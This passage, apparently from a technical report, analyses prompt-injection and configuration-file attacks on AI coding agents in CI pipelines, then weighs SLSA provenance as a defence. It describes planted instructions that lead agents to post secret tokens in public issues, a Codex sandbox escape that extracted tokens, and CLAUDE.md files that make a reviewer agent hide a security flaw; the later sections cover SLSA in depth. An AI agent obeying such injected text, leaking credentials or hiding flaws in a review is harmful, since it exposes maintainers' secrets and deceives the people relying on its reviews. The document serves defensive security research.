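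The Hacker News (2026) describes the publisher as an unknown actor. The theft of the token is also less well documented than its use. Khan had seen unexplained failures in the nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of cache poisoning, but he couldn't establish that the triage agent was the entry point. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the entry to an issue with a prompt injection in its title, opened on 27 January, before Khan had published anything. The dates fit, so the agent is the most likely entry point.

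Checking the package's origin could have exposed the rogue release. StepSecurity found that it came from a user account and lacked the attestations (signed statements about a package's source and build) that legitimate Cline releases carry. But a release built by the poisoned nightly workflow would have come from the project's real pipeline, so its origin might have looked normal.

### Demonstrations at Google and OpenAI

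The cases at Google and OpenAI are demonstrations by researchers, and no malicious release has been confirmed. In the Gemini CLI workflow, anyone who could open an issue could write text that the agent would read. The job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token and a repository token with write access to issues and pull requests. It was permitted to run only a few commands, mostly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues.

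That was still enough to leak the credentials. Daelman, of the security company Aikido, tested the workflow on a private copy with test credentials. A planted instruction led the agent to write the Gemini key and the repository token into the text of the issue, which anyone could have read on a public repository. The agent needed only a command that the maintainers had allowed, because editing an issue also publishes text. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido, which sells a product that looks for this weakness, says at least five Fortune 500 companies have it but doesn't name them.

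The Codex labelling workflow that Wang and colleagues used as their example was the subject of a more ambitious demonstration in November. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026), by Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, describes a route from a GitHub issue to OpenAI's official npm package. Some of Depi's customers had seen its scanner flag the workflow but assumed it was a false alarm because they couldn't believe that Codex would be vulnerable.

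Codex ran in a sandbox that limited its access to files, processes and the network. The job's tokens were outside the sandbox, in the memory of the program that managed the job on the same machine. The researchers got Codex to execute commands, reached that memory through a debugging channel and extracted two tokens. They planned to poison the cache of a more privileged build next, then use a forged release to obtain the identity token that npm accepts for publishing.

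Worty and Madder write that they gained control over the publishing pipeline. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, gives good reasons for a narrower reading. Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, and it didn't show that it could publish a malicious version. Its test sandbox let Codex write to the working directory, whereas OpenAI's public configuration was read-only. The cache step also depended on the workflow's permissions, because GitHub had restricted cache writes in June. The evidence supports an escape from one sandbox configuration, but the rest of the route remains unproven against OpenAI's actual setup.

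OpenAI has since replaced the agent in the public workflow with a call to a model that can't execute commands. This closes the Prompt-to-Agent path even if the model doesn't detect a planted instruction. An outsider's text may still cause the model to choose the wrong label, but a maintainer can correct that by hand.

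## Which files does an agent treat as instructions?

The attacks on Cline and Codex used text that the agent received as part of its task. Before the task begins, an agent's software also searches the repository for files with certain names and gives their contents to the model as guidance from the project's owner. In configuration-file injection, an outsider puts a file with one of these names where the software looks, so the model receives the outsider's words as if they were the owner's.

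### How the files load

Suppose a maintainer of the date library uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and keeps a CLAUDE.md file at the top of the repository. In it, the maintainer explains how to run the tests and asks for a new test with every change to the parser. Anthropic recommends the file for build commands, conventions and standing rules. Claude Code reads it at the start of every session, along with any CLAUDE.md in the directories above the one where it starts. It reads CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories later, when it opens a file there.

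OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex reads AGENTS.md files before doing any work and joins them in order, from the top of the repository down to the working directory, so the file nearest the working directory takes precedence. Google's Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md.

Agents increasingly read each other's files too. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), Copilot's agent accepts all three names as well as its own formats. Recent versions of Claude Code read AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md. So even if a project has none of these files, an agent would accept instructions from a new file with any of several names.

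Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", so Claude usually follows the file but can depart from it. Isbarov and colleagues class the same files as operator-level instructions, where the operator is whoever set up the agent. Both descriptions are fair, because the software can't force the model to obey, but Anthropic tells Claude in its GitHub action to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, and the file would be no use to a project if the agent routinely ignored it.

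### How an outsider supplies one

An agent that reviews a pull request needs the proposed code, so the workflow fetches the merge commit onto the runner before it starts the agent. If the pull request adds or edits a CLAUDE.md, the outsider's version is placed where Claude Code looks for the owner's, even though no maintainer has accepted it. Claude Code identifies the file by its name and location. These are good evidence of who wrote the file on a maintainer's own computer, but they are no evidence in a job that handles pull requests from strangers.

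The ordinary `pull_request` trigger limits the credentials an outsider can reach, but the outsider's file can still change what the agent reports. Isbarov and colleagues also extracted the job's token under this trigger, though in a run on a pull request from a fork, that token could only read the repository.

The secrets this trigger withholds usually include the key the agent needs to reach its model. A project that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' proposals has to supply the key some other way, and `pull_request_target` is the obvious choice. When the researchers switched Google's workflow to that trigger, they could steal its Gemini key.

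Restricting who may start the agent doesn't help if a maintainer starts it on an outsider's pull request. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* describes such a flaw. The action fetched the outsider's branch, loaded a file from it listing tool servers (programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol), and enabled every server on the list. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, once a maintainer or an automatic trigger started Claude on the pull request, the outsider could run code on the runner and take the workflow's secrets. The outsider didn't need to persuade the model of anything, because the software acted on the file directly.

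### Live tests with GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test attacks on agents in real GitHub workflows. For each run, it creates a temporary public repository, installs the workflow and its secrets, opens the pull request or issue, waits for the workflow to finish and then deletes the repository. It uses GitHub's interface to check for visible traces of an attack, such as a token in a public comment. A misleading review leaves no such trace, so a language model judged whether the review had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

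They had good reason to avoid simulation. They tested 69 attack routes on GitHub and compared the results with the predictions of three simulated benchmarks. Fourteen routes worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the most successful benchmark, identified four of these but also predicted success for eight routes that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu identified none. The simulators lacked features of a real runner, such as the file where GitHub's checkout action stores the job's token.

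The study covers eleven attack scenarios and five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Some attacks don't apply to some workflows, which left 23 combinations. The attack succeeded against at least one model in 15 of them. The researchers ran each test five times, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result.

Each of the four agents was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rate as severe. Attempts to hide a flaw from the reviewer worked in five of six combinations, and attempts to steal a credential worked in five of ten. All four attempts to run up the project's bill succeeded. These used a very long pull request description to keep the agent working, which cost the owner up to $1.11 per attempt.

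### The same text in two places

The study's most informative test varied only where the agent found an instruction. Gemini CLI keeps its key away from the commands the agent runs, so the researchers wrote an instruction to recover the key by another route. With each of three Gemini models, the instruction failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request's description and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md.

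In another pair of tests, which concerned the agent's judgement, the pull request added a security module that compared secret values in a way that could give an attacker clues about them. In one test, it also added a CLAUDE.md with an instruction for the reviewer to leave such comparisons to someone else. Claude wrote in that review that the comparisons were fine and mentioned only minor matters. It reported the flaw when the file was absent.

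Seven of the nine models followed both configuration-file attacks the researchers tried on them. That gives 14 comparisons between a configuration file and a pull request description. In ten, the attack text worked only in the configuration file. In the other four, it worked in both places. Two of those four were with GPT-4o mini, and the other two were with two different Gemini Flash models.

| Model | Successful attacks through pull request or issue text | Successful attacks through a configuration file |
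|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

These counts leave out the attacks on the project's bill. The GPT models faced fewer attacks because the Codex workflow handles only pull requests.

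To check whether these uniform results depended on the attacks' wording, the researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases worked in CLAUDE.md and failed in the description. The check covers only one model, with one run per paraphrase, but it makes the wording an unlikely explanation.

The weakness also exists outside GitHub. The researchers moved two Claude Code attacks to GitLab, another code-hosting service, and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Each figure in the table is the number of successes in five runs.

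| Attack and location | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a flaw, CLAUDE.md | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hide a flaw, pull request description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steal a token, CLAUDE.md | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steal a token, pull request description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

On Hugging Face, the token theft worked every time from either place, but hiding a flaw through the description worked only once in five runs. Isbarov and colleagues suspect the agent there doesn't separate the owner's guidance from the text of the task, but they did not examine its internals. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't apply to those companies' own AI products.

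### What the countermeasures cost

The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agent five legitimate review tasks under each defence to see how much useful work it could still do.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed (of 5) | Successful attacks (of 9) | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | All |
| Stop the checkout action from saving the job's token | 5 | 6 | Four that hide a flaw, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
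| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four that hide a flaw, running up the bill |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 | Two through the description, running up the bill |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 | None |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | All, though the agent can't merge the result |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 | 2 | Hiding a flaw through the description, running up the bill |
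| Those three plus trusted authors only | 3 | 0 | None |

The utility column is coarse because it is based on only five legitimate tasks, and a different set could change the ranking. But stopping the checkout action from saving the token takes one line in the workflow and did not reduce utility in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the action, with or without an agent. For projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work, they recommend also restricting the agent's tools and removing Markdown files.

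The trusted-author rule stopped all nine attacks because they came from people outside the trusted list, whose proposals the agent doesn't review under this rule. The date library receives most of its proposals from strangers, so the agent would hardly ever run there. The rule also doesn't protect against a harmful configuration file that someone has already merged.

Restricting tools had no effect on any of the attacks that hide a flaw. An agent can produce a misleading review just by reading the proposal and writing a comment, without running a forbidden command or misusing a credential. The attack succeeds when the review omits the flaw, and a permission system can only block actions. Removing the agent's permission to merge doesn't solve this, because a maintainer who relies on the review may merge the flaw. A manipulated review looks the same to the maintainer as one that found nothing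 wrong.

Removing Markdown files stops attacks that use a configuration file to hide a flaw, but it also keeps the agent from reviewing changes to documentation, which projects usually write in Markdown. The list of files to remove also keeps growing. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from files in another format, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these routes. In Codex, a file called AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md in the same directory, so that name belongs on the list too. Each provider decides which files its software treats as instructions, so a maintainer's list can go out of date with the next release.

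### Loading the project's own copy

A pipeline can avoid much of this drawback by choosing which version of a file to load as guidance. According to OSV, since version 1.0.74 Claude Code Action has replaced the outsider's copies of the tool-server list and the `.claude` settings folder before Claude starts. The replacements come from the branch that the pull request would change, where a maintainer has already accepted them. The same method suits CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md. The agent would follow the project's own guidance and could still review the outsider's proposed edits to it as ordinary content.

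Isbarov and colleagues did not test this defence, so they give no figures for comparing it with the others. It should be less disruptive than deleting the files, because the agent keeps its guidance and the documentation stays in place. A contributor who improves CLAUDE.md would not see the effect until a maintainer merged the change.

This method still depends on a list of file names. A maintainer can rely on the list less by starting the agent in a copy of the default branch and putting the pull request in a separate directory. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not by default load CLAUDE.md files from extra directories the user adds. The separate directory should be outside the one where Claude Code starts, because it picks up instruction files from subdirectories as it works. The rules may differ for other agents and other kinds of file, so the maintainer would need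 to check them.

Both arrangements rely on the review that let a file into the default branch, and that review can miss things. Isbarov and colleagues cite an earlier attack, the Rules File Backdoor, which used invisible characters to hide instructions in files that coding assistants read as project policy. As with the hidden comments in the September campaign, a maintainer could approve such a file without seeing the instructions.

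### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, while older models from the same companies followed them. One argument is that if models keep improving, they will recognise a harmful instruction wherever it appears, so the pipeline won't need to track where each file came from.

The results support this less than they seem to. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most capable Google model in the study, and it followed both attacks. Each clean result also comes from only five runs. With zero successes in five runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate, extends up to about 43% (z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/8.84, where n = 5 and z = 1.96).

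A rate that high is unlikely, since an attack with a 43% chance of success would fail five times in a row only about 6% of the time. Smaller rates are harder to exclude. An attack that worked one time in ten would fail all five runs 59% of the time, and an attacker can open more than one pull request. By the same formula, the researchers would have needed about 380 runs without a success to lower the limit to 1%, and that limit would apply only to the wording they tried. The results also may not hold for the newer models the providers have since released.

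More testing could settle how often a given model resists harmful instructions, but even a model that understood every file perfectly would sometimes need to know who wrote an instruction. A request to publish a credential looks suspicious in any file. An instruction to leave certain security code to another team doesn't, because real projects have such policies. The agent should follow that instruction if a maintainer wrote it but not if the pull request's author did, and the text could be the same in both cases.

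A capable model might work this out by noticing that the pull request itself adds the file, but that is a provenance check based on whatever clues the model happens to see. The repository's history records exactly where the file came from, and the pipeline can act on that record before the model reads anything. It is still valuable for the model to resist harmful text that has good provenance, such as a file with hidden characters that a maintainer approved by mistake.

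### Plugins, skills and tool descriptions

Agents also take instructions from packages written outside the project. A skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions for a particular task, and sometimes scripts. A plugin is an installable package that can contain skills, commands and connections to tools. Pluto Security notes that agents always load a skill's name and description, even when they aren't using the skill. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, Claude can invoke an installed plugin's skills without a request from the user.

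Someone who writes a skill is therefore in a similar position to someone who writes a CLAUDE.md. Red Hat (2026) describes harmful text in an otherwise legitimate skill as prompt injection from a source the user already trusts, and says no automated defence covers it.

Such skills exist, though estimates of how common they are depend on what researchers counted. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that the security company Snyk found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills it examined, including accidents such as exposed passwords. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, less than 0.2%.

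A harmless skill can also become harmful after someone has reviewed it. The security company AIR says it found 925 skills in use whose source repositories outsiders could take over or had taken over, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells protection against such attacks, so its totals call for some caution. But the risk follows from how installation works. Red Hat warns that reinstalling a plugin without a fixed version installs whatever is on its default branch at the time.

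The usual protection is to pin the plugin to a commit hash, as TanStack did with its actions. A reviewer approves one commit, and the marketplace (the catalogue from which agents install plugins) records its hash, so every later installation should supply the same code. Anthropic lets a plugin's author set a version number, which holds the plugin at that version until the author changes it. This is weaker protection because a version number, like a movable tag, can't show whether the contents are the ones someone reviewed.

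### A pin that nobody checked

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that pinning by hash had failed in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit but never checked which code it had received. Git lets different things in a repository have the same name. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this to make the request return other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

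The attacker needed control of that repository, either as a dishonest author or through a stolen account. The user did not have to do anything. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that was already installed. AIR presents working demonstrations and doesn't describe any attack on real users.

The flaw can occur even if the marketplace reviewed the plugin properly and recorded the right hash. AIR points out that a marketplace can't fully fix it, because the agent's own software uses the pin to fetch the code on the user's machine. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent, after fetching the code, checks which commit it actually has and stops if that differs from the pin.

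AIR told all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' pages. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 but did not mention the fix in its release notes. OpenAI listed its fix in the release notes for Codex 0.146.0. Digital Matters found no fix for Copilot, although GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as safe from changes to a repository's branches. Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users and will not repair it. By 18 September none of the four had published a security advisory, so a maintainer who waited for one before updating would have stayed exposed.

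If the date library's workflow installed a plugin, its maintainers would face this problem on every run, because each job starts on a fresh machine and fetches the plugin again. They could instead keep a reviewed copy in their own repository and load it from the default branch, but they would then have to bring in the plugin's updates, including security fixes, by hand.

That option isn't available for tools that run on someone else's server. The server sends the agent a description of each tool, which the model reads to decide which tool to use and how. Whoever runs the server can rewrite a description without changing a file in the project or the version of any plugin. To detect such a change, the pipeline would have to save a fingerprint of the descriptions that a maintainer reviewed and, at the start of each run, compare it with what the server sends.

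## What does SLSA certify, and would it have stopped these attacks?

A pinned hash shows whether a plugin's code has changed since someone reviewed it. People who install the date library from PyPI also need to know where the package came from. They can't tell from its contents whether the maintainers' pipeline built it from their repository or someone with a stolen upload key built it on a laptop. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is a specification that defines what records of its origin should accompany a package and grades how hard those records are to forge.

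SLSA is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A first draft appeared in June 2021, and version 1.0, released in April 2023, covered only building software. In November 2025 SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2, which added rules for managing source code. SLSA's front page still listed 1.2 as current in late June 2026, and there has been no sign of a successor since. Two more sets of rules remain drafts. According to SLSA's *Current activities*, one would help detect tampering with the machines that run builds, and the other would add a record of the outside components a project takes in.

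### The build levels

SLSA groups its rules into tracks and divides each track into levels. The build track has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record exists of what built the package, by what process and from what main input | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
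| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build, then generates and signs the record | Exposes tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Prevents tampering during the build |

SLSA calls this record "provenance". It is narrower than input provenance because it describes how a package was made and doesn't have to list everything the build read.

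A Level 1 record may be unsigned, so anyone can forge it. Forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though SLSA warns that this may be easy. Forging a Level 3 record should be beyond most attackers, and SLSA intends this level for most software releases.

The difference between Levels 2 and 3 depends on the division between a build platform's control plane and its build steps. The platform's operator runs the control plane, which starts each build and writes the record. The project controls the build steps and can make them do anything. At Level 2 the control plane must generate the record and have some protection against interference from the build steps, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that protection. At Level 3 the control plane must generate or verify every field except the names and fingerprints of the files the build produced.

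A SLSA level describes one build, not the components that went into it, so a Level 3 package can contain a library with no provenance. SLSA defines levels this way because otherwise no project could reach a level until all of its dependencies had reached it.

### The source levels

The source track grades how a version of the code came to exist. Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git. At Level 2, nobody may rewrite the project's history or move its release tags, and the hosting service must record who made each change as it happens. Level 3 requires the service to continuously enforce the project's own rules, such as requiring tests to pass before a change enters the main branch. If someone switches a rule off, its record of continuous enforcement restarts.

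At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch. In the date library, each maintainer would need the other's approval. Both would have to approve an outsider's pull request, and review it again if the outsider changed it afterward. Approval in one repository or branch doesn't carry over to another.

SLSA lists some review failures it doesn't address, including a reviewer who approves without reading and a change built to look harmless. It also warns against exceptions to review requirements. In its example, a project requires two reviewers for everything except files ending in `.md`, which it assumes are documentation, and an attacker uses the exception to submit a malicious program. The same exception would let an unreviewed CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md into the main branch.

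### What a provenance statement contains

An attestation has three parts: a signature that identifies who made the statement, a subject that identifies the file, and a set of claims about that file. A build record for the date library might look like this, with the format simplified and the fingerprints shortened:

```
subject
    name                   date-library-2.4.0.tar.gz
    sha256                 5b1f...
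claims: SLSA build provenance, version 1
    buildType              GitHub Actions workflow
    externalParameters
        repository         the date library's repository
        ref                tag v2.4.0
        workflow           release.yml
    resolvedDependencies
        source code        commit 7fd1...
    builder                GitHub-hosted runner
signature                  from the build platform
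```

The subject's digest, here a SHA-256 value, is the package's cryptographic fingerprint. The build type tells a reader how to interpret the remaining fields.

External parameters are the values that whoever started the build could choose, in this example the repository, the tag and the workflow file. A tag can be changed to point to a different commit, so the resolved dependencies record the exact commit the platform fetched.

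Resolved dependencies can also include tools and libraries, but even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list them. SLSA also leaves ordinary use of a build cache out of the record, and consumers are supposed to infer from the builder's identity that the cache was safe. The record could therefore omit a poisoned cache and still meet SLSA's requirements for its contents. The 2021 draft had a fourth build level that required a complete list of dependencies, and that level may return.

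The consumer has to work out the record's SLSA level from the builder's identity, because the record doesn't include the level. That identity covers all the software, machines and people that the consumer has to trust for the build to be sound.

### Why the consumer has to check external parameters

SLSA's build rules assume an attacker who can start a build and upload packages but can't change the project's repository. Such an attacker can use an uncompromised platform to make a harmful package by starting a build with harmful inputs. For example, a workflow may let the person who starts it choose compiler settings, including one that changes how the finished program behaves. The platform has no record of which settings the project considers acceptable, so it can only record what the person chose.

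SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted. The platform must record them, and someone who knows what the project intended must check them. Internal parameters, which the platform sets, don't need this check because the consumer already trusts the platform.

The specification also states the attacker's goal formally. Suppose a build with parameters P produces a file with digest X, and a build with parameters P′ produces a file with digest Y. Users of the package expect P, and the attacker wants them to accept Y, so the attacker needs a record that links P to Y. The attacker can run the P′ build and falsify its record, which a signature makes harder, or interfere with a genuine P build so that it produces Y with a record that matches what users expect. TanStack's attacker interfered with a genuine build.

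To verify the date library's package, a program run by PyPI or by a user would take these steps:

1. Check the signature against a list of trusted builders, which also gives the highest level the verifier accepts from each one.
2. Calculate the package's digest and compare it with the subject, then check that the claims are in the expected format.
3. Compare the builder, source repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject the package if there is a parameter it doesn't recognise.
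4. If it has the records, check the dependencies in the same way.

The third step needs a source for the expected values. The maintainers could register them with PyPI, or a program could accept the values from the first release it checks and raise an alert when those of a later release differ. SLSA recommends that registries check each package at upload, because one check protects everyone who installs the package.

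This comparison is easier with fewer external parameters. If the record contained every command in the build, the expected values would change with almost every release. SLSA advises keeping the commands in a file in the repository, so the consumer only needs to check which repository and file the platform used.

### What Level 3 requires of caches, keys and successive builds

A Level 3 platform must isolate each build, even from other builds of the same project. A build must not have access to the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. Builds running at the same time must not be able to affect each other. Each build must start in a fresh environment, unaffected by anything an earlier build left behind. The platform may not allow outside access to a running build unless that access is recorded in the provenance.

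A build must also be unable to put false entries in a cache that another build uses. SLSA requires the output to be identical whether or not the build uses the cache. It recommends computing each cache key from everything that went into the saved files. An attacker can still copy the key of a legitimate entry and save a malicious file under it, as in one of SLSA's examples. To prevent this, either the control plane alone must write to the cache, or each entry must have its own Level 3 provenance.

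The TanStack attacker did much the same by saving files in the cache under the key that the next release would compute. GitHub's June cache restriction blocks that route, but SLSA's rule is stricter because it requires that no run be able to plant a false entry, no matter who started the run.

These rules only ensure that a well-intentioned build runs securely. They don't require the platform to refuse a risky build, so a project can still use a Level 3 platform to download and run a stranger's code.

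### The dispute over TanStack's attestations

On the day of the attack, StepSecurity reported that the malicious packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and several other reports made the same claim. The claim was alarming because Level 3 is SLSA's highest build level. The worm later spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath.

In its reply, the SLSA project agreed that the attestations were valid but disputed that they met Level 3. It argued that npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2 and that a platform meeting Level 3 would have prevented the cache poisoning.

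The project is right about the level. Engineers from Google and GitHub described npm provenance as Build Level 2 on SLSA's blog in May 2023, three years before the attack, so the project didn't invent the classification to protect itself. A valid signature authenticates the record but doesn't show that the platform isolated its builds. TanStack's workflows shared a cache, which was enough to rule out Level 3.

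The project's claim about the cache is also well founded. If the release job could not have restored files that another run had altered, the attacker's code would not have reached the job through the cache.

To reach Level 3, however, TanStack would have had to change how it builds its packages. The current way to reach it on GitHub is to build through a shared, reusable workflow written outside the project. The SLSA project acknowledges that this moves trust from a project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow. The workflow would also have to avoid the repository's ordinary cache, or it could restore the same poisoned files.

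The reply is less convincing when it treats the token theft as a breach of the rule that protects the platform's secrets. That rule concerns secrets such as the signing key, whereas TanStack's release job was supposed to have an identity token, which it needed to publish to npm. If hostile code reached the job by another route, a well-protected signing key would stop it from forging Level 3 provenance, but the code might still be able to upload a package with weaker provenance or none. For the protection to work, npm or the people installing the package would have to require Level 3.

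The SLSA project concedes that SLSA doesn't assess whether a workflow's trigger is safe, so TanStack's use of `pull_request_target` was outside its scope. The same mistake can expose publishing credentials without affecting a build. The project also concedes that valid evidence can't make a build safe once hostile code runs inside it. TanStack's attestations correctly identified the builder, repository, workflow and branch, and a consumer who compared all four with the expected values would have accepted the packages.

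The project suggests that monitoring could have caught what this comparison missed. Both release runs that published malicious packages failed, and a package published by a failed run should trigger an alert. Such an alert would have worked at TanStack, but only because the attacker's code happened to break the tests.

Rebuilding the packages is a better check on this kind of attack. An independent party builds the same source code on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. The malicious files at TanStack were in the cache, not the repository, so a clean rebuild would have produced a different package. The comparison is only useful if the build is reproducible, meaning the same inputs always give exactly the same output. Many builds aren't reproducible, and making them so can take considerable work.

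### How SLSA would have fared against other attacks

The compromises described earlier failed at different points, so no single level would have stopped them all.

| Attack | Would a check of build provenance have exposed it? | What else in SLSA could have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | No, all the expected values matched | The cache rule at Build Level 3 |
| elementary-data | Not by itself, because the project's own pipeline published the release | Evidence of two-person review at Source Level 4 |
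| Cline's rogue release | Yes, it had no attestations, unlike legitimate releases | Nothing more needed |
| Trivy's redirected tags | No, other projects fetched the actions directly from the repository | The ban on moving tags at Source Level 2 |

In the elementary-data attack, a Level 3 platform would have built the malicious file that the attacker had added to the repository. A consumer could have rejected the release for lack of review, but only if the project normally supplied evidence of review and the consumer required it. Trivy's attackers might also have switched off the ban on moving tags first, if the service account whose token they had stolen could change the repository's settings.

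The Cline attack would have been the easiest to catch, because npm or a user's installer would only have needed a rule that rejected any Cline package without provenance. The evidence was available, but no such rule stopped the release.

### Evidence, policy and verification

An attestation is evidence of what happened. A policy states what a consumer will accept, and verification compares the two. For the date library, the evidence might be that GitHub built version 2.4.0 from a certain commit using `release.yml`. One company might accept any release built that way, while another might also require two people to have reviewed the commit. The companies can reach different decisions from the same evidence, and either can tighten its policy later without asking the maintainers to rebuild the package.

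Witness, an open-source tool, separates recording build steps from checking packages. It signs a record of each build step, then fails any package that breaks a signed policy (Pogorelec, 2026, *Witness*). The policy also needs protection, because an attacker who could add a repository to the list of approved sources could get a malicious package accepted with accurate evidence. SLSA suggests that two people review any change to the policy's expected values.

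Verification takes so much work that few users do it. The Kubernetes project, which makes software for managing computing clusters, has signed its container images (packaged programs ready to run) since version 1.24. The signature confirms that an image went through the official release process, but not how it was built or from which source. Provenance can supply that information, but Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) points out that a user would need to know, for every project, who builds the image, which identity signs the provenance, and which builder and repository to expect.

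Showing provenance more clearly may help. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (November 2026) announced a new security tab on PyPI that does this. A person choosing a package could check the tab, but an automated pipeline that installs hundreds of packages needs information that a program can act on.

### Verification summaries

SLSA's verification summary attestation lets a consumer delegate the checking. A verifier the consumer trusts examines the package's attestations, applies a policy and signs a short statement of the result. Kubernetes has adopted the format for the images in its public registry.

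For the date library, the main fields might be:

```
subject               sha256 5b1f...
verifier              PyPI's package checker (imaginary)
resourceUri           date-library 2.4.0 on PyPI
policy                release policy, sha256 1234...
inputAttestations     build provenance, sha256 abcd...
verificationResult    PASSED
verifiedLevels        Build Level 2
```

The consumer still has to check the signature, the verifier's identity, the package's digest, the result, the level and the resource field. Without the resource check, an attacker could replace the date library with a different package that had legitimately passed under its own name, and supply that package's valid summary. The digest and signature would be correct, but the summary would be for a package the user hadn't asked for.

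A summary can also include the number of the package's dependencies that reached each level, so the consumer doesn't have to trace them all. A company can use a summary to show that a product passed verification without revealing its suppliers or the details of its pipeline.

Source code can have summaries too, and they matter more here because SLSA doesn't define a common format for the detailed evidence. GitHub may record a review differently from another hosting service, but both can issue a summary that gives a commit's source level. A project can add its own results, such as whether a particular analysis tool ran, under names that mark them as the project's claims rather than SLSA's.

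The consumer now depends on the verifier, and SLSA warns that a summary gives no protection if the verifier is compromised. Even an uncompromised verifier can apply too weak a policy. One that checked only for a valid signature and the expected builder, repository and workflow would have passed TanStack's malicious packages at Level 2. The summary's optional list of input attestations and the policy's fingerprint would let an investigator reconstruct that decision, but by then people would already have installed the packages.

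## Can SLSA's method govern what an agent may read?

A company that installs the date library can check the package's attestation against a policy before running any of its code. An agent that reviews pull requests is a consumer of text, and its pipeline could make the same kind of check before the model reads anything.

Two of SLSA's design principles suit this use. SLSA advises examining a few platforms closely and then automatically verifying what they produce. The date library's maintainers can't vet every contributor, but they can decide how far to trust GitHub's records. SLSA also prefers explicit attestations to inferences from a platform's settings, which it calls "almost impossible to get right and keep right". TanStack's release job relied on such an inference. It had publishing rights because a maintainer's merge had started it.

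### The translation, piece by piece

An agent's context is all the text the model uses to choose its next step. The table treats each item in that context as a package.

| In SLSA | For an agent's reading | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | An item of context, such as a file, a comment or a tool description | Holds with changes: the pipeline must save a fixed copy of anything that can change |
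| Digest | A hash of the exact text the model will receive | Holds |
| Builder | The delivery channel, such as a branch, an issue or a tool server | Holds with changes: a channel can identify the sending account but not how the text came to be written |
| Source review | The review state of that exact text | Holds for merged files, fails for most issues and comments |
| Consumer's policy | An admission rule | Holds, if the pipeline applies it outside the agent |
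| Recorded dependencies | A list of what the agent read | Holds as a record, fails as a list declared in advance |
| Isolation between builds | Separation between items in one context | Fails |

The hash carries over most easily, but the pipeline has to compute it from the right text. A hash of an issue's displayed page would not cover the hidden commands in September's campaign. If the workflow shortens a long issue before giving it to the model, it should hash the shortened text as well. A match shows that the agent is getting the text someone approved, but the reviewer may still have missed something in it.

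GitHub matches SLSA's builder less closely. A build platform makes the package and can document how it was made, whereas GitHub only relays a comment and records which account posted it.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, offers a rule that would keep a pipeline from reading too much into such a record. Koch wrote it for evidence about finished engineering work, but it applies equally well to an agent's inputs. Each source of evidence has a profile of the properties it can establish. For a piece of evidence e:

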